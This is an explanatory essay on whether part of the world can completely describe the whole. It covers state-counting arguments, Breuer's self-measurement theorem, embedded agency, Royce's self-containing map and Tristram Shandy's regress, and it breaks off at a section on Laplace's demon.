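# Can a part of the world hold a complete description of the whole?

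## What it means for a part to represent the whole

Any reasoner made of matter, such as a brain or a computer, is part of the world it reasons about. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have asked whether such a part could hold a complete description of the whole world, itself included. Many have answered no, usually on the grounds that the part has too little room. The answer affects how far prediction could go in principle, what an observer can find out about a system that contains the observer, and how an agent should reason when it cannot hold an accurate picture of its surroundings.

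Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the difficulty in *Embedded Agency* with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sits outside the game, interacts with it only through the screen and controller, and can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy is an embedded agent, a physical part of the environment she is reasoning about and trying to change. She must therefore be smaller than her environment, and Demski and Garrabrant conclude that she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. But a road map is also smaller than the country it represents, so whether their conclusion holds depends on what it takes for one thing to represent another. A toy world is enough to define this exactly.

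### States, bits and codes

Suppose the entire world is a row of ten switches, each either up or down. The four switches at the left end serve as a memory, and the other six are the rest of the world.

A state of this world is a complete specification of it at one moment, which here means a list of ten switch settings. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, observes that the state of a whole is often just a list of the states of its parts. In his example, a radio announcer gives the state of a marathon by giving every runner's position on the road. One switch has two states, two switches have four, and ten have 1,024. The memory's four switches have 16 states, and the six switches outside it have 64.

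Counting how many times the number of states doubles is easier than counting the states, and each doubling is one bit. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), which founded information theory, measures storage this way. A device with two stable positions stores one bit, and N such devices store N bits because together they have 2^N states. Shannon chose a logarithmic measure partly because two punched cards should have twice the capacity of one, whereas the number of states squares. The storage capacity of a system, in bits, is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of its states that a reader can tell apart. The row of switches has a capacity of ten bits, and its memory has a capacity of four.

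How much information a part can hold depends on how many of its states the observer or mechanism reading it can distinguish. Ashby describes a semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions, for 64 combinations or six bits. A distant observer who cannot see which arm is which can distinguish only 36 signals, a little over five bits. Likewise, a switch lever may come to rest at many slightly different angles, but it stores only one bit if the mechanism that reads it responds only to up and down.

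A memory also needs a code, a rule that pairs its states with the things they stand for. Suppose the four memory switches are set to down, up, up, down. If the code copies the first four outside switches, this setting means that the second and third are up and the first and fourth are down. If the code gives the number of raised outside switches in binary, the same setting means that all six are up.

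A code always covers a set of possibilities. Ashby imagines two soldiers, captured by different countries, whose wives each receive the message "I am well". One country lets its prisoners choose between that phrase, "I am slightly ill" and "I am seriously ill". The other permits only "I am well", which therefore means no more than "I am alive". The wives learn different amounts from the same words because the sets of possible messages differ. Shannon likewise required a communication system to work for every message that someone might send, because the designer does not know which one it will be.

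If a part of the world relies on a code to describe the whole, some part of the world has to carry that code. Suppose someone decrees that the memory setting "all down" stands for the exact state the ten switches are in now. Four bits then seem to capture ten, but only because the ten settings have moved from the memory into the code. A telegraph company can keep its codebook in an office, away from the wire, but there is no place outside the world to keep a code. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Is "information is physical" contentful?*, calls it a tautology that a piece of information must have some physical embodiment to exist in the physical world, and this applies to codebooks too. How large the code must be remains a question, and defenders of short descriptions think it could be very small.

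### Exact and approximate representation

An exact representation assigns a different state of the part to each possible state of the world. McCabe (2018) states in *Universe creation on a computer* that one system can represent another exactly and completely if and only if it can code at least as much information as the other can. The part need not resemble what it represents, or make the information quick or convenient to extract.

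By this standard, the four memory switches can exactly represent any four of the outside switches, but not all six, because 64 outside states would have to share 16 memory states. They fall even further short of representing the whole row of ten, which has 1,024 states. The comparison is this simple only when the number of states is finite. McCabe points out that if a part and a whole both have infinitely many states, those states may pair off one to one.

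An approximate representation lets several states of the world share one state of the part. The binary count of raised switches is an example. It takes seven values, from zero to six, so it fits into the memory and leaves nine settings unused. But "three up" covers twenty different arrangements of the outside switches, and nobody can tell from the memory which one is actual. A model that groups states together in this way is called coarse-grained.

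A coarse-grained model can be complete at its own level. Ashby gives the example of multiplying numbers while tracking only whether they are odd or even. Even times even is even, odd times odd is odd, and even times odd is even. These rules capture a minute fraction of the truth about multiplication, but they always determine whether a product is odd or even. Ashby also describes a machine with five states, in which *a* goes to *e*, *c* goes to *a*, *d* goes to *b*, and *b* and *e* stay where they are. An observer who cannot tell *a* from *d*, or *b* from *e*, still sees a regular machine, because *a*-or-*d* always leads to *b*-or-*e*. If the observer instead lumps *a*, *b* and *c* together, the machine sometimes stays in that group and sometimes leaves it, for no visible reason. The amount of detail a model discards is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness, which depends at least as much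 on which details it discards.

### Four tasks

The claim that a part cannot hold the whole could be about any of four tasks: storing the world's present state, storing its whole history, identifying which of many possible worlds is actual, and predicting the future. Writers often treat these as the same task, though their requirements differ greatly.

To store the world's present state exactly, a part needs at least as much storage capacity as the world. The row of switches has a capacity of ten bits, but the memory has only four. The laws that govern the switches change this requirement only if they rule out some states. If only 16 of the 1,024 states could ever occur, four bits would be enough.

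How much storage the history needs depends on the law the switches follow. If they can flip freely, recording the whole row once a second for a minute takes 600 bits. Suppose instead that the memory switches stay fixed, while every second each of the six outside switches takes the setting of its left-hand neighbour and the leftmost takes the setting of the rightmost. The pattern then repeats every six seconds, and one snapshot of the row, together with the law, is enough to work out every earlier and later state in the minute. Many physical theories resemble this example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* notes that in a wide class of them, if the state at one time settles the future at all, it settles the past too. Under such laws the history takes hardly more storage than the present, although someone still has to compute it. But if a law pushed every switch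 down within the first second, the later states would be the same whatever had come before, and only a separate record could preserve the past.

To work out which world is actual, a reasoner starts with a list of candidates and narrows it down. Identifying the right candidate can take very little information. One bit is enough to choose between two candidates, however vast each of them is, and twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one candidate among 1,048,576. Storing the list takes much more. If Alexei does not know which game he is playing, he has to hold in his head every game he might be playing. Demski and Garrabrant point out that standard Bayesian reasoning works this way, starting from a large collection of possible environments and ruling out those that conflict with what the agent observes. Emmy cannot store such a collection, because she has no room for even one fully detailed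 candidate.

A part may also lack the evidence to tell which state the whole is in. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for both classical and quantum systems, whether or not they evolve by chance. In the row of switches, for example, if all 1,024 states are possible, each reading of the memory is compatible with 64 settings of the switches outside it, so the memory cannot distinguish between those settings.

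Having a description is also different from being able to discover it. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, by Calude, Campbell and colleagues, uses the mathematician John von Neumann's distinction between passive and active self-description. An outsider could give a finite system a program that correctly simulates that system, and the program could fit inside it. In general, the system could not have found the program by inspecting itself. The program would be a recipe for the system's behaviour rather than a second copy of all its parts.

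In *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, Wolpert defines a computer as predicting if it receives a question about the state of the world at some later time and gives the right answer before that time. Answering a narrow question can require much less than the full state. In the ring of six, the setting of one switch a second from now depends on a single bit, the present setting of its left-hand neighbour. A four-switch memory has room for a forecast of any four of the six switches at a given later second, but never of all six.

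In other respects, prediction needs more than storage does. A part with ample memory but a slow processor may finish its calculation after the event. The information it needs may also be far away. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside a little longer. A month earlier, the light from that star had not yet entered the solar system. Even if nothing travels faster than light, the facts that determine what Mary will do in a month are spread through a sphere one light-month in radius.

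### Determinism and prediction from inside

Determinism is the thesis that, given how things are at one time, the laws of nature fix how they go afterwards. The ring of switches is deterministic in this sense. The thesis can be true even if nobody can work out what follows. The usual illustration obscures this because it features Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect that knows the exact state of the world and its laws and computes the whole past and future. The inhabitants of a deterministic world may have nothing like the demon's resources. A four-switch memory beside the ring cannot forecast all six switches, since their settings do not fit into four bits, even though the law fixes every later setting. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, also denies that determinism guarantees that a predictor could exist inside the world.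 Conversely, parts of a world can be highly predictable when the world as a whole is not deterministic.

An argument from lack of storage fails once the part has enough states, but a diagonal argument holds even if memory is unlimited. In a diagonal argument, a machine receives a prediction of its own behaviour and then does the opposite. Wolpert used this kind of reasoning to prove that no computer inside the universe can predict everything correctly, even if it is infinitely fast and infinitely dense, so long as the universe could contain another computer as powerful.

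According to the counting argument, no part of the world can hold a complete description of the whole, because the whole has too many states for any part to represent. According to the regress argument, a complete map of the world from inside would have to contain a map of itself, which would have to contain another, without end. Both arguments raise the question of whether a perfect predictor must be outside the world. Those who are less pessimistic reply that a regular world may have a short description, that a rough model is enough, or that an agent can look at the world when it needs a fact instead of storing it beforehand. The strength of these replies depends on how much information a region of space can hold, how much precision long-range prediction needs, what an observer can learn about a quantum state, and whether a computer inside a universe could simulate the whole of it.

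## The view that the whole has too many states for any part

The simplest case against a complete description from inside is arithmetical. McCabe makes it while asking whether a computer could represent the universe that contains it. Set out in full, his argument has four premises:

1. A part represents the world exactly only if each possible state of the world has its own distinct state of the part.
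2. The part has a finite number of possible states, N, so its storage capacity is log2 N bits.
3. Each state of the part is compatible with several states of the world, because the rest of the world can vary while the part stays the same. The world therefore has more than N possible states.
4. If there are more than N things to label and only N labels, at least two of the things must share a label.

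Therefore, at least two states of the world correspond to the same state of the part, so the part does not represent the world exactly. Premise 1 is a definition and premise 4 is arithmetic, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny either that the part has finitely many states or that the rest of the world can vary independently of it.

In the row of ten switches, the memory has 16 settings for the world's 1,024 states, so under any code each setting must stand for an average of 64 states. A code could reserve fifteen settings for one state each, but the last setting would then have to stand for the other 1,009.

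A larger memory narrows the gap but does not close it. If the memory used nine of the ten switches, it would have 512 settings for 1,024 states, so each setting would still have to represent two states. When the part and the rest vary independently, their numbers of states multiply, so their capacities in bits add. The part therefore falls short by exactly the capacity of the rest, which is six bits for a memory of four switches and one bit for a memory of nine.

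The biologist John Maynard Smith made this argument in the London Review of Books, in a review of Karl Popper's *The Open Universe* (1982). Laplace's argument for determinism had persuaded him at about sixteen, but he later gave it up because "No calculator smaller than the universe itself could contain the necessary information". The remark needs slight qualification, because the limit depends on how many states the calculator has, which need not correspond to its size, and the information is "necessary" only for predicting everything. Popper, as Maynard Smith reports, rejected Laplace's argument on similar grounds but did not think that determinism itself could ultimately be refuted.

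### Agents that model the world they are in

Demski and Garrabrant consider how the shortage of room affects reasoning. To model its environment in every detail, an embedded agent would also have to model itself in every detail, and this self-model would be as big as the whole agent. An agent that can store a billion bits would need all of them to record its own state, leaving none for its surroundings.

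Keeping track of several possible states takes even more memory. Naming one of the row's 1,024 states takes ten bits. But a reasoner who must be able to record any combination of states as still possible needs one bit for each state, or 1,024 bits. That is about a hundred times the capacity of the world being reasoned about.

Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the hypotheses an embedded agent can hold do not include the true world. Bayesian theory often assumes instead that the agent gives the true environment some probability at the start, a condition called realizability. Without realizability, the agent still has a guarantee that its predictions will never fall far behind those of any hypothesis it holds. The total shortfall is at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's initial probability, so a hypothesis that starts with probability 1/1,024 can outperform the agent by no more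 than ten bits, however many predictions they make.

The agent can predict almost as well as the best model it has, but other guarantees no longer hold. Its probabilities may swing between wrong hypotheses forever. Events to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent may happen more or less often than that, and its conclusions about hidden quantities or about what causes what may be badly wrong.

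Demski and Garrabrant's main example of a theory that avoids the problem by assumption is AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across all of them. No program could produce AIXI itself, so it has to be more powerful than the environments it reasons about. The existing proofs that its actions are optimal also assume realizability. Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI defines rationality only for an agent much bigger than its world. They don't object to its being impractical, since they are happy to study idealisations that nobody could run.

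Demski and Garrabrant also concede that, depending on the definitions, an agent smaller than the world might contain the right model of it. The agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. The counting argument cannot rule this out, because it concerns the storage of arbitrary states, and a regular world may have a short description. The agent's difficulty would then be calculation, which matters because Bayesian reasoners are supposed to know everything that follows from their beliefs. An agent that cannot tell what a hypothesis predicts cannot tell how much an observation should change its confidence in that hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant's case for a new theory of reasoning therefore still holds, but their statement that an embedded agent cannot store even one correct hypothesis is true only if a hypothesis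 has to spell out the world's state in full.

### Breuer's theorem

Breuer proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This limit is similar, but the proof doesn't compare the number of states in the part with the number in the whole. Szangolies (2018), in *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, places the theorem in a line of work on self-reference in physics. In 1977, Dalla Chiara considered how self-reference affects measurement in quantum theory, and Breuer extended the inquiry to classical systems.

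The theorem assumes that the observer is a proper part of the system, meaning that the observer is in the same state in at least two different states of the whole. Mayburov (2008), in *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse*, notes that such a pair exists in every nontrivial case. He finds this obvious for classical systems, because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (quantities that can vary independently) than the whole.

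The proof begins with a complete state of the whole and discards everything except the observer's own state, which physicists call the restriction of the larger state. Anything the observer perceives or remembers at that moment must be a feature of this restricted state, since the observer has nothing else to store it in. If two states of the whole have the same restriction, the observer perceives and remembers the same things in both, and so cannot tell which is actual. Because the observer is a proper part, at least one such pair exists, so the observer cannot distinguish all the states of the whole.

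The reasoning can also start from the observer. Mayburov (2010), in *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse*, describes an inference map, which leads from the observer's state back to a state of the whole that restricts to it. The theorem implies that this map can be ambiguous, and for the four-switch memory it always is. Sharper introspection would not help, because Mayburov already assumes that observers can tell apart any two of their own states that differ at all.

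The result covers both classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they change. The proof concerns a single moment, so it doesn't depend on how one state leads to the next. It also works for any kind of state, provided that the state of the whole determines the state of the observer. The theorem applies even to a team of observers who share all their records, because the team is still a part of the world, unless its members make up the whole of it.

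Quantum theory adds to what the observer misses. Two quantum systems can have correlations that do not show up in the state of either one alone. Physicists call some of these EPR correlations, after a 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. Breuer derives as a corollary that observers cannot measure the EPR correlations between themselves and an outside system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Quantum Mechanics* applies the theorem to the universe, which has no outside observer. A quantum state of the universe that included all the correlations between its parts would contain information that no observer could obtain, even in principle. The physicists Louis Crane and Lee Smolin respond by dividing the universe in two and using a quantum state only for what one part can observe of the other.

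Because the theorem is so general, it guarantees only one pair of indistinguishable states. It does not establish how many such pairs there are, or whether the differences between the states would matter to anyone. The theorem applies equally to an observer made up of nine of the ten switches, which is ignorant of only one switch, and to an observer ignorant of nearly everything.

It also leaves open whether observers can know their own states, since everything hidden from the four-switch memory lies outside it. In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts (2005) argues that they cannot know them completely. In his model, an observer tests a property by interacting with a system and ending up in a state that indicates yes or no. The observation is perfect if the answer is yes whenever the property holds, whatever state the system was in. If a property either definitely holds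 or definitely does not, the observer must also be able to test for its absence. Aerts uses a diagonal argument to show that observers have some definite properties that they cannot observe perfectly in themselves. The argument does not depend on a shortage of states, but it sets a high standard for self-knowledge, because the observer must produce a correct answer about each property as well as have it.

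### What a part gets for nothing

By a lower standard, a part can represent itself without extra memory. If each setting of the memory stands for itself, the four switches perfectly record their own state, and Demski and Garrabrant's self-model, which is as big as the agent, is the agent itself. The same 16 settings still have to represent the outside switches, so this frees no memory for anything else.

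However, those settings can describe both the memory itself and switches outside it. Suppose the memory copies the first four outside switches. Each reading then reveals eight of the ten settings, the memory's own four and the four it has copied, leaving only four possible states of the row instead of 64. Copying has cut the row's possible states from 1,024 to 64, because the memory can no longer differ from the switches it copies, but it has not increased the memory's capacity.

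If the memory had five switches and copied the five outside it, the row would have only 32 possible states, and the memory could distinguish all of them. Half of this world would then be enough to determine the state of the whole. Maynard Smith's calculator would therefore not strictly have to be as large as the universe. It would need as much capacity as everything outside it, and its state would have to be perfectly correlated with the state of everything outside. A brain or an ordinary computer falls far short of that capacity, because almost the entire universe is outside it.

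To record the rest of the world, a part also needs a memory that starts blank, or at least in a known state. If the five memory switches are certain to start all down, the row has 32 possible starting states, one for each arrangement of the outside switches, and copying turns these into 32 matched states. If the memory could start in any position, the row has 1,024 possible starting states, and a law that never merges two states into one cannot turn these into 32.

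*The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) studies this requirement in a model of classical particles, each with a position and a momentum. An observer learns about a separate object through a physical interaction that uses a "ready" system. The initial state of this system may be fixed, partly fixed or open, and no process in the model can make it more informative. The observer's record is some feature of its own final state, which might be only the positions of its particles or the complete state.

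An observer whose ready systems are only partly fixed can learn at most half of the object's variables, even if the observer's complete state serves as its record. Gonda and colleagues also find that observers face tighter limits in predicting an object's later state than in working out its earlier one. Requiring that measurements give the same result when repeated can be more restrictive than either task alone. These limits come from the interactions that the model's laws allow and from what is fixed at the start, not from a lack of room, since the ready system can be as large as anyone likes. The laws allow only a narrow class of interactions, roughly those of free particles and springs, so the figure of one half may not carry over to classical physics in general. Still, in this model a part can have enough states to store a description that it cannot learn.

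### Laws that tie the rest to the part

A law of nature could perfectly correlate the memory with the rest of the row without any copying. If only 16 states of the row can ever occur, and the memory has a different setting in each, its setting fixes the position of every other switch. Premise 3 of the counting argument is then false. Breuer's theorem does not apply either, because although the memory is only four of the ten switches, no two possible states of the row give it the same setting.

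The memory must differ from one possible state to the next. If it were all down in each of the 16 states, the world would be just as restricted, but you would learn nothing from reading it about which state was actual.

Weaker laws help less. Suppose exactly five of the ten switches are always up, which leaves 252 possible states. If all four memory switches are up, exactly one outside switch must be up, and there are six ways for that to happen. If two memory switches are up, three outside switches must be up, which can happen in twenty ways. Each setting of the memory switches leaves between six and twenty possibilities for the outside switches, instead of 64. The conservation laws of physics likewise fix a total but leave open how it is distributed. An exact representation would be possible only if the laws ensured that nothing anywhere could be different unless the part were different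 too. Under such laws, a pebble on a distant planet could not have lain an inch to the left unless something in the observer's brain had also been different.

Someone who reads the memory must also know the law, so the law needs a place in the world, just as a code does. Gonda and colleagues similarly note that what their observers know depends on the record and also on knowing what interaction took place and what starting states were possible. They treat this extra knowledge as background information that need not be in the record. That is reasonable in a study of one observer and one object, but anyone adding up the storage needed to describe the whole world would have to include it.

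### Infinitely many states

The counting argument also assumes that the part has finitely many states, so it does not apply to the infinite case McCabe allows for, in which the states of the part can be paired one to one with those of the world.

In an endless row of switches numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the even-numbered switches can serve as the memory. Switch 2 stands for switch 1, switch 4 for switch 2, switch 6 for switch 3, and so on. Every arrangement of the entire row then has its own distinct setting of the memory, although the memory is only every other switch. For any arrangement of the odd-numbered switches, exactly one setting of the memory makes the description true, because each memory switch must match the earlier switch it stands for. With that setting, the memory correctly describes the whole row, including itself, like a map that contains endless maps of itself.

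Breuer's theorem still applies to this row. The memory could have had the same setting with switch 3 in the other position. The description would then have been false, and nothing in the memory would have shown it. An infinite memory can therefore contain a complete and correct description of the world, but its setting does not distinguish that world from others unless something guarantees the match.

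Two infinite collections can also differ in size. If the part had only as many states as there are whole numbers, while the world's states formed a continuum like the points on a line, the part would again have too few states to match each state of the world with a different one. McCabe therefore holds that a digital computer could represent the universe exactly only if the universe were discrete. The computer would also need infinitely many states within a finite volume, which is possible only if there is no finite limit to the information a region of space can hold.

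## The view that a complete map would have to contain itself

The regress argument starts from the fact that a part describing the whole world must also describe itself, including its own description, and so on without end. This endlessness alone does not rule out a complete description from inside, because an endless row of switches can hold an endless series of maps of itself without contradiction. The regress rules out such a description only if something besides endlessness goes wrong.

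### A perfect map of England

In the best-known illustration, the American philosopher Josiah Royce (1899, *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*) supposes that someone levels a patch of English ground and draws a map of England on it. An ordinary map of England can lie on English soil without difficulty, but this one must show every contour and marking on the country's surface, natural or artificial. The map is one of those markings, so it must include a small picture of itself, which must include a smaller one, and so on. An observer with perfect eyesight who found a last map, with no picture of England inside it, would know that the mapmaker had failed.

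Royce conceded that nobody could physically make such a map, but he was interested in where the infinity comes from. The mapmaker's single aim, to draw a precise map of England on the surface of England, is enough to require infinitely many maps. Royce then left out the mapmaker and imagined a revelation that a perfect map already exists somewhere in England. Anyone who believes the revelation must also believe that the whole endless series of maps exists at once.

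He needed the example for a dispute with the English philosopher F. H. Bradley. Peters (2008), in *Resemblance made absolutely exact*, calls them the two leading absolute idealists in the English-speaking world at the time. Both believed that reality is ultimately a single all-inclusive experience, the Absolute, but they disagreed about whether human thought can explain how the many things in the world make up this one whole.

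In Bradley's argument, as Royce reports it, a relation C joins a thing's two qualities, A and B. If C is something in addition to A and B, a further relation D must attach C to them, then E must attach D, and so on. Bradley also held that an actually infinite multitude contradicts itself, so he concluded that thinking in terms of things and relations gives us only appearance. Royce used the map to argue that a single consistent plan can require endless variety. Although nobody could draw such a map, he went on to call it "a type and image of the universal constitution of things".

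Bradley replied in 1910 that Royce's illustration contained an obvious fallacy. A copy has to be something other than its original, and drawing a map on English soil changes England, but Royce seemed to assume that the copy left the original as it was. This is a serious problem for a mapmaker who works in stages. Once she has drawn what she surveyed, the country contains a drawing that her map does not show, and adding it changes the drawing again. However, each correction affects a much smaller area than the one before, and the corrections converge on a single pattern. If that pattern were already on the ground, it would need no correcting. Bradley's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone could finish the map, but it does not show that the map is self-contradictory.

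The Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges first came across the map in about 1921, in a book by Bertrand Russell. He later presented a description of it as a quotation from Royce, though Peters points out that it is a much shortened paraphrase. The Christian Science Monitor's *Jorge Luis Borges on fiction and reality* reprints the passage in which Borges asks why it disturbs us that the map includes itself. He answers that if characters in a story can be its readers, then we, its readers, may be fictitious too. According to Peters, Royce thought such figures revealed the truth about the universe, while Borges was more interested in how perfect duplication fails.

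### How far down the maps can go

Suppose the country is a square 600 km on each side, the scale is 1 to 1,000, and atoms on the surface lie about 0.2 nanometres apart.

| | Length of side | Atoms on the surface |
|---|---|---|
| The country | 600 km | 9 × 10^30 |
| First map | 600 m | 9 × 10^24 |
| Second map | 0.6 m | 9 × 10^18 |
| Third map | 0.6 mm | 9 × 10^12 |
| Fourth map | 0.6 micrometres | 9 million |
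| Fifth map | 0.6 nanometres | 9 |
| Sixth map | 0.6 picometres | none |

The fifth map would have to show all of England with nine atoms, and the sixth would be less than a hundredth as wide as an atom. But if one atom makes one mark, even the first map is inexact, because it has only a millionth as many surface atoms as the country, and each has to stand for a million others. The maps inside it only make the loss of detail easier to see. A scale of 1 to 2 would allow 51 maps instead of five, but each atom of the first map would still have to stand for four.

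Royce noted that a world of indivisible particles could still have a perfect map if each particle of the map matched one particle of the land. Such a map needs as many particles as the land has, so if the land has finitely many, the map cannot fit on only part of it. Royce recognised that a perfect map inside England requires infinitely divisible space.

In continuous space, a line 0.6 m long has as many points as a line 600 km long. Each point on the long line can be matched with a different point on the short one, a millionth as far from the end. Shrinking a figure brings its points closer together without reducing their number, so the hundredth map inside England would contain as much detail as England itself.

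Royce remarked that the maps would cluster around a limiting point whose position could be exactly determined. For example, suppose a straight road is 600 km long and its map is painted on the road itself, starting 300 km along and ending 600 m later. A place *x* km along the road then appears on the map at 300 + *x*/1,000. The first map runs from 300 to 300.6 km, the second from 300.3 to 300.3006, and the third from 300.3003 to 300.3003006. Only one point lies inside every map. It is at 300.300300300… km, where *x* = 300 + *x*/1,000, so the map shows it at its own location.

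There cannot be a second such point. The marks for the two points would be a thousandth as far apart as the points themselves. But each point coincides with its mark, so the two distances would also have to be equal. That is possible only if both are zero, which would make the two points the same.

The mathematician Stefan Banach proved the general result, known as the contraction theorem, in 1922. It concerns a rule that sends every point of a space to a point in the same space and always reduces distances by at least a fixed proportion. If the space has no gaps, the rule leaves exactly one point where it was. The theorem also applies to a map turned sideways or crumpled, provided that the map lies within the country it depicts. But on a map made of atoms, no atom coincides exactly with what it depicts. At a scale of 1 to 1,000, the atom nearest the fixed point represents a patch of ground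 that is a thousand atoms wide and contains that atom.

### Infinity as a part that matches the whole

Royce took his mathematics from Richard Dedekind, who had used this kind of self-mapping to define infinity. For Dedekind, a collection is infinite if its members can pair off one to one with the members of a proper part of it, meaning a part that leaves something out. The points of England pair off with the points of the perfect map, which takes up only a small part of England. Such a map can therefore exist only if England has infinitely many points, because any proper part of a finite collection has fewer members than the whole.

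Russell (1919), in *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy*, uses the whole numbers in place of the map. Doubling pairs 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on, so the even numbers are a map of all the whole numbers. Doubling again gives the multiples of 4, which are a map of the map, and doubling once more gives the multiples of 8. The rule that produces the first map also determines all the later ones. Adding one instead of doubling gives a map that leaves out only the number 1.

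Leibniz and many others had argued that infinite numbers are impossible because there would be as many even numbers as whole numbers, making the part equal to the whole. Russell answered that "equal" has several meanings. If it means that the members of two collections can be paired one to one, a part can equal the whole without contradiction, and people believe otherwise because they are used to finite collections. This removes Bradley's reason for treating an infinite multitude as absurd, but his puzzle about how relations attach to things does not depend on that reason alone.

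The idea of an infinite collection can be consistent even if no such collection exists. Dedekind tried to prove that one does exist, using the thoughts that a person could have. Any thought can be paired with the further thought that it is a possible object of thought. Royce's version begins with "To-day is Tuesday", continues with "This is one of my thoughts", and then reflects on each new thought in the same way. But people stop after a few steps, and a finite brain need not have room for every thought in the series. Russell feared that all such proofs were fallacious, and he thought that logic gave no conclusive reason either to believe in infinite collections or to reject them. Whether a real country could contain Royce's map therefore depends on facts about matter and space.

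### Tristram Shandy's autobiography

A description can also fall behind because it takes time to write. After a year of writing his life story, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* has almost reached the middle of his fourth volume but has got no further than his first day. He calculates that he has 364 more days to write about than when he started, and that the more he writes, the more he will have to write.

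Russell (1901), in *Mathematics and the Metaphysicians*, argued that Shandy would leave no day unwritten if he lived for ever and never tired. Shandy would describe the first day in the first year, the hundredth day in the hundredth year, and so on, so he would eventually describe every day. Dedekind's definition explains how this is possible. Each day can be paired with the first day of the year in which Shandy describes it, so all the days of an endless life can be paired one-to-one with a small part of those same days.

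Sterne's Shandy is also right, because the backlog never stops growing. After *n* years he has described *n* days and lived another 365*n*, so he is 364*n* days further behind than when he started. After a century, that is 36,400 days. He will not describe his hundredth birthday, roughly day 36,500 of his life, until his 36,500th year of writing. He eventually describes each day, but at no point has he described them all.

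Russell's argument also needs storage that grows without limit. Shandy has to keep his finished pages and remember every day he has lived but not yet written about. If he could remember only 36,400 of these days, he would begin to forget some after a century of writing, and those would never get into the book, even though he has endless time to write it. Svozil traces a later use of Shandy to Popper, and *Physical Unknowables* recounts that Popper applied self-reference to physics.

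Eventually Shandy will reach the days on which he was writing, and a complete account of those days has to include what he wrote. The regress this creates is finite, because each passage he quotes is about an earlier day, and following the quotations back leads to a time before he began to write. The quotations are also short. If every day's account is the same length and takes a year to write, one day's writing is 1/365 of an account, so quoting it makes the account less than 0.3 per cent longer.

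Shandy would face an endless regress if each day's account had to be complete by that night and had to quote everything he wrote that day, including the account itself. He avoids this by describing only the past, so his description is always out of date.

### What the regress adds to counting

The regress argument does not separately prove that a complete description is impossible. In a world with finitely many details, it depends on the counting argument. The series of maps is impossible only because the country has more details than the map has marks, which already makes the first map inexact. In a world with infinitely many details, the counting argument may not apply, and the regress then leads to an endless series rather than a contradiction.

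This view does explain why adding memory doesn't help a part that keeps a full, separate record of itself. Each bit added to the memory is one more bit to record, so the record fills the whole memory, however large it is.

A rough self-model needs far less memory. If the memory needs 900 bits for the rest of the world and a tenth of its own size for the self-model, 1,000 bits are enough. The self-model can contain a still rougher model of itself within its 100 bits. Royce observed that an inexact map need not contain a visible picture of itself. On the map outside a railway station, for example, a red dot can stand for the signboard, the map on it and the dot itself, without anything drawn inside the dot.

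The regress argument also assumes that the part needs a second copy of itself, which can be false. When five memory switches always match the five outside them, each memory switch stands for both itself and its partner, so the memory contains no smaller memory. Royce's map has to contain smaller maps because he requires a separate mark for every detail of the country, including the details of the map. Exact representation, as defined for the row of switches, does not require this.

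### Copies, rules and pointers

A mapmaker could never finish drawing every inner map, but she could mark the border of the second map and write inside it, "and here, this same map again, at a thousandth of the size". This finite instruction determines every map in the series. A reader who wants a detail from the fifth map can find it by applying the instruction repeatedly. Similarly, the equation *x* = 300 + *x*/1,000 fits on one line, although the number it defines has infinitely many decimal places.

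The instruction is accurate only if the ground inside the border contains the whole series of maps. If the ground contains only the written instruction, the country doesn't contain the endless maps it describes, and a perfect map should show the words instead. A finite rule can therefore describe an infinite pattern without providing the space or material for it.

Computers often use a pointer, which is the address of something stored elsewhere. A folder can contain a link to itself, and opening the link repeatedly leads back to the same folder each time, though the disk holds only one copy of it. In a memory of a billion bits, the address of any bit takes only 30 bits, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion.

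A text can even specify itself word for word without a pointer. One example is the instruction: *Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who obeys it writes the same instruction. The text contains a quotation of only its first half, and the command to write that half twice supplies the rest. Programmers use the same method to write programs that print their own text. A related question is whether a program could simulate the universe in which it runs.

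Unlike a copy, a pointer cannot preserve an earlier state of the memory, because it leads to whatever is there when someone follows it. An agent that wants to compare its present beliefs with yesterday's must have saved yesterday's beliefs, or enough information to reconstruct them. To work out how it would behave with one belief changed, it needs a model of itself that it can alter without changing itself. A full copy for either purpose would take as much room as the state it copies, so a finite agent can store a full copy of only part of its memory.

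Whether a regress is harmful depends on how its stages are related. If it is raining, then it is true that it is raining, and true that this is true, and so on forever. This is harmless because the rain does not depend on any of the later truths. Bradley's regress is also harmless if the relation C joins A and B directly and the further relations merely follow from that. But it is harmful if C cannot join A and B until D has joined C to them, because every relation would then need another relation to join it first, and nothing would ever be joined.

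The same test applies to the maps. A mapmaker who must finish the map inside each map first will never finish any of them. A pattern already present in continuous space does not depend on a last map, so it can contain the whole series. With finite storage, a regress is also harmful if every stage needs its own fixed amount of room, however small, because enough stages will fill any store. A part can avoid this by using a rule or a pointer to refer to itself in full, which takes little room, but it still needs room to represent whatever can vary independently in the rest of the world.

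## Must a perfect predictor stand outside the world?

A part of the world can refer to itself with a short rule or pointer, but a predictor of the whole world must also work out what it will do next. Laplace's demon avoids this difficulty because Laplace did not describe it as part of the world.

### Laplace's intellect

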